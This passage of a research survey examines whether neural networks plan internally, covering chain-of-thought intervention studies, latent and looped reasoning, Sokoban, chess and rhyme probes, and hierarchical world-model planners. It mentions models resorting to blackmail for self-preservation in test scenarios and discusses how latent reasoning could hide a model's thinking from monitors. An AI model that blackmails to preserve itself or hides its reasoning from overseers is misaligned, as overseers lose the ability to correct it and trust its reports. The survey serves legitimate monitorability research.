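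Much of the model's written reasoning came after it had in effect decided. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and made it choose a move immediately. On the median decision, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the text also announced a decision, the model's preference had nearly always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

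Other experiments seem at first to contradict these. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave nine open models maths, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points and made seven kinds of change, such as inserting wrong steps, made-up facts, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then let the model continue. Most models usually still reached the right answer. Two of the strongest were still right more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps in a row.

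The difference is that these models could keep writing, whereas in the swap experiments the command or forced choice came straight after the foreign text. These models typically wrote something like "Wait", identified the problem and returned to the task. Recovering from an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made reasoning in maths 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model. A faithful paraphrase did the most harm, because it removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less.

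Models often fail to notice subtler tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected changes with only very modest accuracy, and did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. This makes sense because, when a researcher changes the text, a transformer recomputes its stored states from the changed version and keeps no copy of the original for comparison.

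Changing a single step is also a poor test, because other steps can repeat its content. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that such changes rarely mattered, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced steps that had looked unnecessary and found that accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, but by 8.8 points on a logic test whose steps depend closely on one another.

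In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with repetition by having the model repeatedly rewrite everything after a sentence until the sentence's content no longer came back. In scenarios where a model can resort to blackmail, they found that its sentences about wanting to preserve itself had little effect on whether it did so. A model's stated reason can therefore have little effect on what it does, even when its reasoning as a whole steers its actions.

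Written reasoning can count as one thought process under the one-network reading, because in these tests one network wrote a plan, and changing the plan changed the action that followed. But each case has to be judged separately, since some of what a model writes has no influence on what it does next.

### Reasoning without words

If words carry too little information, a network could pass its latent states on directly. In a *continuous chain of thought*, the top layer's state becomes the next input and the model writes nothing. Coconut, a method from 2024, does this. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) points out that the raw state lacks the guidance the model normally gets from weighing possible next words.

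Wang and colleagues keep the word and add the state. Their network combines the two into the next input:

next input = (*W* *h*) ⊙ σ(*V* *e*)

Here *h* is the top layer's last state, *e* represents the word just written, *W* and *V* are learned, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. The word controls how much of each part of the state passes through. This adds under 1% to the computation per token. With a billion parameters, these networks matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about one and a half times as much text, and they often reasoned in fewer words. A billion parameters is small by current standards, so the gain might not carry over to the largest models.

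Another approach, the *looped transformer*, runs the same layers several times before writing anything, which adds depth without adding parameters. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes two fairly small recurrent networks from 2025, HRM and TRM, that solved Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. In theory, loops can do anything that a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, according to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). When both are limited to a logarithmic number of rounds, loops can do strictly more. A loop updates the states of all tokens at once, whereas a written step adds a single token.

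Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used the method in part of GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models, released in September 2026. AI safety experts feared that developers would no longer be able to check what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down any long chain of reasoning.

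Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the loops contributed. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that they even explain why Astra writes shorter reasoning. In his view, a better model makes fewer mistakes and needs less written reasoning.

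It isn't always obvious whether a model is reasoning in words. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can't understand what passes between the rounds, and 1.1 times if they can. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a token counts as readable only if the model first learned to use it by imitating material that people understand, and no later change to the design changes what it is used for. By this rule, the opaque serial depth of open models has grown slowly, but designs like Wang's could increase it enormously.

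These methods give a network more room to work on a plan without writing it down, but none of them guarantees a blended thought. The plan, the expected result and the next action could still sit in separate parts of a latent state and hardly affect one another.

### What is left of the objection

The simplest argument against counting written reasoning as one thought process is that its parts come one after the other. The agent wrote its plan on one line and its command on the next, whereas the walker steps off the kerb while she is on her way to get milk. Words also leave things out. For example, "Go back to the corner" doesn't specify how to turn or where to step.

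But working in sequence can't by itself disqualify a machine from having one thought process, since in Byrnes's own theory people compare their options in turn. People also talk themselves through problems, sometimes aloud. The walker might mutter "bridge shut, footbridge, shop closes at six" and she would still be thinking. The written lines are also connected inside the network. While it writes the command, its attention draws on the stored states of the plan, so the plan can influence the act within the same forward pass.

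In that theory, however, whole thoughts are compared in turn, and each of the fish's two options already contained both a movement and a destination. A machine may therefore go through its options one at a time, but the pass that produces "turn round" should also encode the route and the expected result. News about the bridge should change all three without the model first having to write a new sentence.

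Small models do badly by this standard. Mouseli and Moayedi studied cases where Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a background job then locked it. The model moved the file anyway in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning, and in 21 with it. In another test, they changed only the statements about locks in the model's finished reasoning. This shifted its answer about whether the file was locked, but changed its action in just one pair of histories. They also traced the answer and the action to different parts of the input, which is evidence against one state producing both.

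Okcu and colleagues saw something similar on the grid. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. In the decisions they followed most closely, the model changed its preferred move 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about the current situation switching between right and wrong. When they tried to steer the model by adjusting its latent states instead of its text, it made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random adjustment of the same size.

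This evidence has weaknesses. The models have between 8 and 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have. When Mouseli and Moayedi altered the facts in the reasoning, they left its conclusion unchanged, and a person rereading her own notes might also follow the conclusion even if the facts had been changed. The failed adjustments may have missed the part of the network that held the plan. Replacing the whole latent state of the last twelve tokens did redirect the model in about a fifth of cases.

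So written reasoning doesn't satisfy the one-state reading by itself, and in the small models tested so far it seems to compensate for a weak connection between what the network represents and what it does. The objection that words lose detail also holds, but how much is lost depends on the task. A plan for repairing a program can be written out with almost no loss, while most of the content of a plan for guiding a hand or a foot would have to stay in the latent states.

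## Do networks without a built-in planner plan internally?

The experiments with files and grids mostly changed the text that a model had written. A more direct test of the one-state reading is to look inside a network for numbers that represent intended actions and expected events, and change them.

To find internal plans, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's latent states. They record these states in thousands of situations, label each one with what the network did later, such as "turned left", and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe also predicts correctly in new situations, the states contain information about the coming turn.

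The network may not use that information, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, but the model doesn't need to plan to write them. Similarly, a probe that read "she will take the footbridge" from the walker's brain might only have detected that she was looking at a fence.

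In an *intervention*, researchers change the network's latent states and observe the effect on its behaviour. If altering the supposed plan makes the network carry out a different one, the altered states must have had some influence on what it did. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives. But a large enough change can disrupt any network, so careful researchers also try random changes of a similar size.

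### A network that plans its moves in Sokoban

The most complete evidence comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained such a network by model-free reinforcement learning. It earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off and 0.01 for every step. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It keeps its latent state from one move to the next. This state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square.

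The network has no explicit world model, yet it rivals MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches through a learned one. The network also solves more levels when it gets extra computing time before its first move. This behaviour suggests planning, though a large collection of learned rules might also produce it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network. For every square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict that this would never happen. Probes given the network's states did far better than probes given only the board.

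When the answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes change as the network computes. In one example, the network starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the arrows became steadily more accurate predictions of its later actions.

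They then tried to make the agent take a route it would not have chosen:

1. They built levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. Left alone, the agent takes the short one.
2. From the trained probe, they took the list of 32 numbers, *w*, that it uses to recognise "the agent will never step here".
3. They added this list to the network's state, *g*, at squares on the short path, so that *g*′ = *g* + *w*.
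4. At the first square of the long path, they added the list for the direction that leads onto it.
5. They let the agent play. They repeated step 3 on every move, but stopped step 4 once the agent had entered the long path.
6. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long path.

A second set of levels repeated the test with a box that could reach its target by a short or a long route. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table compares the success rates with those for random lists of numbers.

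| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | With random numbers | Box goes the long way | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The intervention ruled out the short path and suggested a single step of the long one. The network worked out the remaining steps itself, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, its arrows had moved to the long path within four moves. The test is a little easy to pass, because step 4 pushes the agent directly towards the first move, and only one other path remains once the short one is ruled out.

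*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network finds its routes. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a *channel*, which is in effect a map of the whole board. Many channels each represent one direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

The network starts routes at the boxes and the targets at the same time, and extends them square by square until they meet. The weights that extend a route encode where a push in each direction takes a box, so they form part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes remain, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

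To test whether the network relies on these maps, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves, so that the network had to work from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Changing values in the box channels to alter the agent's actions worked in 86% of cases.

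"Model-free" therefore describes only how this network was trained. The network learned to predict where pushes will lead and to reject routes that fail, though nobody programmed it to. It also extends the parts of a route at every square in parallel, which suits its hardware and avoids the inefficiency that Byrnes expected of a recurrent network that learned tree search.

This network is also the best example so far of a system that satisfies the one-state reading. An arrow for a box is both an intended push and a prediction of where the box will go, much as in Byrnes's theory of the cortex. The next move comes from the same maps, and changing the route changes the moves. Bush and colleagues also show the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear during play, which is fairly similar to the closed bridge.

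However, the network's design helped it a lot. Sokoban moves affect only neighbouring squares, and the network had a separate set of numbers for every square, so it didn't have to learn to represent the board as a map. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Byrnes's sentence was about the most popular algorithms, which don't include specialised puzzle solvers.

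### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a transformer with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The transformer has 15 layers, takes each of the 64 squares as a token, and chooses a move in one forward pass. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

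Many chess moves need no planning, so Jenner and colleagues selected difficult positions. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and the white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the latent state of one square from the altered run into the original run, a method called *activation patching*. In the middle layers, patching the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential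 of the ordinary squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found that one attention head (one of several attention mechanisms in a layer) often copies information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero lowered the odds of the correct move by enough to turn a 50% chance into 18% or less. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

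The opponent's reply mattered much less than one would expect if the network were looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, but they aren't sure.

A network could also see one good continuation without choosing between several, so Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Interfering with the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other, as expected if the network considers both. Cruz found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the traces were weak by the seventh. The results varied a lot with the type of position, and Cruz found hardly any look-ahead in some kinds of puzzle.

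Engines modelled on AlphaZero, such as Leela, train their networks to match the results of a tree search, so Leela isn't quite an example of a network that learned to plan without a planner. It may instead have learned to reproduce the results of search in a single pass, as LeCun wants Mode 1 to reproduce the results of Mode 2.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then "forget". It attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Similarly, a person can see that a plan works and still reject it because it feels wrong.

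### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model has no board on which to draw a route, but planning ahead can help it write rhyming poems. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its latent state already contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit".

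Suppressing the "rabbit" pattern changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model also changed the earlier words so that the line still made sense. The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

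Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom works at Anthropic, turned this into a definition with two requirements. A model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (*forward planning*), and the representation must also influence the words before the planned word (*backward planning*). The simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model can't choose reliably between "a" and "an" unless it already represents the noun.

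Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, but did worse when they switched off its patterns for the noun. Amplifying the same patterns corrected many of the errors in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. This meets their definition of planning, but the planning extends only one word beyond the next.

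Three 2026 studies disagree about whether open models plan a whole line of verse. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach the most positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning universal. They calculated the average difference between a model's states after lines ending in one rhyme and after lines ending in another, then added 1.5 times that difference to the model's state at the end of a new first line. This worked on all 23 models they tried, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, though less well on the models that were worst at rhyming. In one poem, changing the rhyme to "-ight" turned the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

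Hanna and Ameisen's couplet tests were much less encouraging. The researchers could switch the larger Qwen models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the models then wrote before the rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models planned backward from the rhyme.

The third study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), helps explain the difference. It tested 14 models with both probes and patching. In the largest models in all three families studied, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but only Google's Gemma-3-27B used the information there. Replacing that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme switched Gemma's rhyme 63% of the time. The same replacement had almost no effect in the other 13 models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models took the rhyme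 from the last word of the first line instead.

If a model attends to "pain" whenever it needs a rhyme, then altering its state at "pain" is much like editing the word in the text. The rhyme would change even if the model chose it only at the end of the line. Most of the successful steering by Maar and colleagues was at this word. Their second test is harder to explain without planning. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining text. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so something earlier in the second line had prepared for that rhyme.

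Models may start preparing for a rhyme quite late. In the Qwen models, Hanna and Ameisen sometimes found a pattern for "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". Most of the evidence fits a model that prepares for a rhyme within a few words of the end of the line, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and a few others choose a rhyme earlier.

Model size probably isn't the only reason for the difference. Maar and colleagues could also steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the line break, whereas Ma and Rui had no success there with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for patching, so the 63% is a rough figure, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

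### Do subgoals form by themselves?

A chosen rhyme is a goal for one line, but hierarchical planning needs subgoals that a network can put in a useful order. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looked for such subgoals in networks trained only to predict.

A transformer learned from records of agents that crossed a grid to visit coloured places in a certain order. A second type of network learned from records of a simulated four-legged robot that did the same task by moving its joints. Both networks were trained to predict each next action and, with less weight, what the agent would observe. The records contained no rewards and no mention of the goals, but the actions depended on the goals. For example, an agent heading for blue might turn left at a wall where one heading for red would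 not. A probe on the grid network could identify which subgoal the agent was pursuing, with confidence that increased as the agent moved.

For the intervention, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small controller for each subgoal. It changes the latent state halfway through the network:

*e* ← *e* + *U* *e*

Here *e* is the state and *U* is a grid of learned numbers. When the researchers switched on the "blue" controller, the network produced all the movements needed to reach blue. By switching on controllers in the right order, they got it to complete longer tasks with colour combinations it had never seen.

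The network couldn't find those new orders by itself. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning, random attempts succeeded about once in a million, so it almost never received a reward to learn from. They then added a second network, a *metacontroller*, which generates controllers and decides when to change from one to the next:

*z*ₜ = *β*ₜ *z̃*ₜ + (1 − *β*ₜ) *z*ₜ₋₁

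In this equation, *z* is a code for the current controller and *z̃* is a newly proposed one. A *β* near 0 keeps the current controller, and a *β* near 1 switches to the new one. The metacontroller received no information about where one subgoal ended and the next began, but in the robot task its switches matched the actual subgoal changes almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning could then try out whole subgoals instead of single movements, and it solved tasks on which the other methods failed.

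Training on prediction alone produced subgoals and the skill to reach them, which is about half of a hierarchy. The researchers added the part that puts the subgoals in a new order, and it had to be trained with access to whole recorded episodes, including their later steps. The data also helped, because the recorded agents were already moving from subgoal to subgoal and the network only had to find that hierarchy.

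Kobayashi and colleagues compare the metacontroller to LeCun's configurator, and argue that learning to predict actions helps make it possible to discover subgoals. This supports the view that prediction teaches planning. But they also found that training with reward failed to teach the network to combine the subgoals when it explored one action at a time, which is how laboratories usually train language models. They did not test whether a large language model has similar subgoals that a metacontroller could use.

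### Where learned search fails

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that ordinary training fails to teach networks a very simple planning task. In the task, several roads lead out from a central square, each passing through a series of named places. The network gets a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring places and must write the route from the square to the end of one particular road.

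Only the first step is difficult, because the network has to trace the links back from the destination to choose the right road. After that, it can look up which place comes next. In standard training, called *teacher forcing*, the network predicts each token from the correct text before it, not from its own earlier output. The training text always supplies the correct first step, so the network quickly learns to follow links and never learns to choose a road. With five roads, it chooses correctly about one time in five. The same kind of network can learn the task if it writes the route backwards, because then every step is a lookup.

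Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also explain why language models plan so little. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the next prediction, so the mistake does little harm. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes. The Sokoban network fits that explanation, since it learned from reward and had to continue from the position left by each bad push.

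Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find a path through a network of linked points. They used practically unlimited examples, which ruled out another possible explanation for failure, a shortage of data. With the right mix of training examples, the transformers did learn to search. For every point, they worked out which other points it leads to, and each layer combined these results to reach further. As the number of points grew, however, the transformers had more trouble learning the task, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out intermediate steps solved the problem.

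These results are serious evidence against the idea that scale alone produces a general search procedure, but weaker evidence about what a language model can do with a practical problem. The transformers were small and were trained only on abstract links, whereas a large model has learned from text in which people search, get stuck and turn back. A large model also rarely has to search blindly, just as someone looking for a way across a river doesn't have to consider every street in town.

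### How far ahead, and at how many levels

The longest internal plans are in a network that plays Sokoban. Some of its channels predict movements up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict them from there to the end of the level. Repeated computation seems important for this. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examined a smaller version with a single layer that runs only once per move. It also had a plan, but only a short-term one, and it did much worse on levels that needed more foresight.

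The planning horizon seems far shorter in language models. The rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that information about future tokens falls off sharply with distance when a model generates random samples, although this information increases as the model settles into a pattern. Probes for exact tokens probably underestimate planning, because a writer can know what a paragraph will argue without knowing its eighth word.

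Planning far ahead doesn't require planning at several levels. In the Sokoban network, the long-term channels hold the same kind of single-square moves as the short-term ones, but for later steps. A box's route arguably sets subgoals for the agent, which has to walk round behind the box before pushing it, but neither group tested whether the network represents the task that way. The robot experiment has two clear levels, but people built the upper one.

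Nobody has found a general planner inside a language model either. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen models have separate mechanisms for different tasks, and Maar and colleagues found that models use different attention heads for rhyming and answering questions. Both groups found stronger planning in larger models. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones these groups studied, so their internal planning could be considerably better.

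Rhymes also test only part of whether a model acts, predicts and plans in one thought process. When the planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku changes, the words it writes next change too, which links plan and action within one state. But nothing outside the poem responds to what the model writes, so it has no consequences to predict. Tasks on a grid with walls come closer to testing all three abilities. Adjusting the Sokoban agent's latent states rerouted it in over 90% of levels, while Okcu and colleagues' adjustments to gpt-oss-20b's latent states hardly ever produced the intended move. gpt-oss-20b responded far more to changes in its written reasoning, so it seems to have kept much of its plan in the text.

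## Can learned world models plan at several timescales together?

By 2022, when Byrnes wrote his sentence, engineers had already connected learned world models to planners. Their systems covered much of his list, but most worked at a single timescale. Most planners that search at several timescales using world models learned from images date from 2026.

### Planners with one timescale

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its engineers wrote the search procedure but left out the rules of the games, so MuZero had to learn a model to search through. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, describe its three learned functions:

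- *h*, the representation function, turns an observation into a latent state.
- *g*, the dynamics function, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward.
- *f*, the prediction function, takes a latent state and estimates how promising each action is and how much reward will follow in the long run.

The search uses *g* to simulate one sequence of actions after another. In slightly simplified form, it starts each simulation with the action that has the highest score on this formula:

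*Q* + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that began with this action, or zero if there are none. *P* is *f*'s estimate of how promising the action is. *N* is the number of simulations so far, and *n* is the number that began with this action.

Suppose *f* gives the bridge a *P* of 0.9 and the footbridge 0.1, because the walker usually takes the bridge. The simulations return a value of 0.01 for the bridge, which is shut, and 0.8 for the footbridge. The first nine simulations start with the bridge. By then its score has fallen to 0.28, against 0.30 for the footbridge, so the tenth simulation starts with the footbridge and returns the much higher value. Out of fifty simulations, 41 start with the footbridge. MuZero chooses its real move according to these counts and then searches again from the new position.

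The Dreamer programs, which began in 2019, use a world model to train their policies. According to the survey *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), the first Dreamer learned its policy purely from sequences that its world model generated. When Dreamer acts, the policy picks an action from the current latent state without a search. Later versions learned Atari games and a wide range of control tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded data. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

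| Part of Byrnes's sentence | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | Chosen after a search | Chosen directly by the policy |
| Short-term prediction | Next latent state and reward | Next latent state and reward |
| Long-term prediction | One number for future reward | One number for future reward |
| Flexible plan | A new search before every move | None while acting |
| Hierarchy | None | None |

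In both programs, the same latent state feeds the predictions and the choice of action, which is part of what the one-state reading requires. But MuZero's plan is in a search tree outside the network, and Dreamer compares consequences during training, not before it acts. The long-term predictions also lack detail. From a single low number, the walker could tell that her evening will go badly, but not that the shop will be shut.

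Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can act over very long periods without a hierarchy if it has been trained on the task. The planners described below solve much shorter tasks, but they can pursue a new goal without further training.

### Why long plans defeat a flat planner

A flat planner that looks far ahead must repeatedly feed its predictions back into its model. Suppose each prediction adds one unit of error and enlarges the error it inherits by 10%. After *n* predictions the total error is (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1, which is about 4.6 units for four predictions and 36 for sixteen. A coarser model that covers either span in one prediction, and is always off by ten units, would be less accurate over four steps but much more accurate over sixteen.

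*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), co-authored by LeCun, reports this pattern in models trained on videos of robot arms. To predict two seconds ahead, the detailed model needed up to sixteen consecutive predictions and the coarse model needed one. The detailed model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model beyond a second and a half.

The number of possible plans also multiplies with every step, so a fixed number of samples covers less and less of them.

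A distant goal may also give the planner no guidance. Zhang and colleagues, who built H-JEPA, mapped the distances between latent states in a maze. At the most detailed level, nearly all places away from the goal looked equally far from it, so a planner that improves its actions by reducing this distance has no direction to follow until it is close.

Together, these problems make a planner's success rate fall quickly as the goal gets farther away. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) tested a flat planner called LeWorldModel on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner succeeded 94% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 53% at 50 steps and 18% at 75.

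### Options and Director

Researchers in reinforcement learning have had a formal description of large steps since 1999, when Sutton and two colleagues defined the *option*. An option consists of:

- the situations in which it may start,
- a policy that chooses the small actions while it runs, and
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

The option "cross the footbridge" could start anywhere on the near bank, with a policy for walking and a rule that stops it on the far bank. The rule should also stop the option if the walker finds a locked gate, so that she can choose another option instead of continuing to push.

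A planner has to account for how long each option lasts. If an option earns reward *R* over *τ* steps and ends in state *s′*, its value is *R* + *γ*^*τ* *V*(*s′*), where *V*(*s′*) is the value of that state and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99, ending in a state worth 1 adds 0.90 to the value of a ten-step option but only 0.37 to that of a hundred-step one.

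Director, which Danijar Hafner and others published in 2022, was an early hierarchical agent with a learned world model. At regular intervals, an upper policy picks a latent state as a goal, and a lower policy learns to reach it. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) presents Director as a modern form of the work on options, because Director learns its own space of goals from pixels.

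Wang and colleagues point out that Director's world model still predicts one small step at a time, so working out where a goal will lead means simulating every step on the way. The upper policy also learns from the reward for a particular task, while the lower one earns its reward by reaching the goals it receives. Director has a hierarchy of goals, but neither policy searches through alternative plans before acting.

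### Two timescales in one latent space

HWM, the planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, has a separate world model for each timescale. The lower model predicts the result of individual actions. The upper model predicts the next *waypoint* from the current one, where waypoints are states some distance apart in a recording. A small network compresses the agent's actions between two waypoints into a *macro-action*, a short list of numbers. In the maze tests, eight numbers represent ten steps of movement.

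The upper planner searches over macro-actions, and the first state predicted in its plan becomes the lower planner's subgoal. The lower planner can use that state directly because both models use the same latent space.

| Task | Distance to the goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes | 5–8 squares | 100% | 100% |
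| Unfamiliar mazes | 9–12 squares | 84% | 95% |
| Unfamiliar mazes | 13–16 squares | 44% | 83% |

The second level helps most when the goal is far away. A flat model with slightly more parameters than HWM solved only 15% of the longest Push-T tasks, so network size alone doesn't explain the gain. Compressing small movements into macro-actions also helps. When the upper planner had to choose all the small movements in a step instead of a macro-action, success in the hardest mazes fell from 83% to 37%.

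### One planning cycle of H-JEPA

H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues published in October, gives each level its own latent space. One of its tests is Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The planner receives a camera image, readings from the robot's body and an image of the robot at its destination. At the start of an attempt, the three-level version goes through these steps:

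1. It encodes the present and the goal at every level. Each encoder works on the output of the level below.
2. Level 3 starts with 400 sequences of five macro-actions. Each macro-action covers 20 time steps, so the planner looks 100 steps ahead. It calculates where each sequence ends and adjusts the actions to bring that point closer to the goal, up to 90 times. It keeps the best sequence.
3. The first state in this plan, 20 steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 2. Level 2 improves 100 sequences of two macro-actions, each covering ten steps. It translates the predicted result into level 3's terms to compare it with the subgoal.
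4. The first state in level 2's plan, ten steps ahead, becomes the subgoal for level 1. Level 1 improves 100 sequences of ten commands to the robot's eight joints.
5. The robot carries out the ten commands. The planner then discards all its plans, takes a new image and starts again.

An attempt lasts up to 350 steps, so there can be 35 of these cycles. The horizon at the top shrinks as the attempt goes on.

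By the time the robot moves, the system has chosen its next commands, predicted their results and set a coarse route for the next 100 steps. This covers most of Byrnes's list. But in the next cycle, the planner makes a new plan instead of revising the old one. If the robot keeps to the same route, the planner has found it again from a slightly different starting point.

### What the extra levels contribute

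Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with LeWorldModel, the same flat planner Caselli and colleagues used. Besides AntMaze and Push-T, they tested the planners on FourRoom, where a dot moves between rooms while a second dot wanders as a distraction, and Cube, where a simulated arm picks up and places a cube.

| Task | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
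| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

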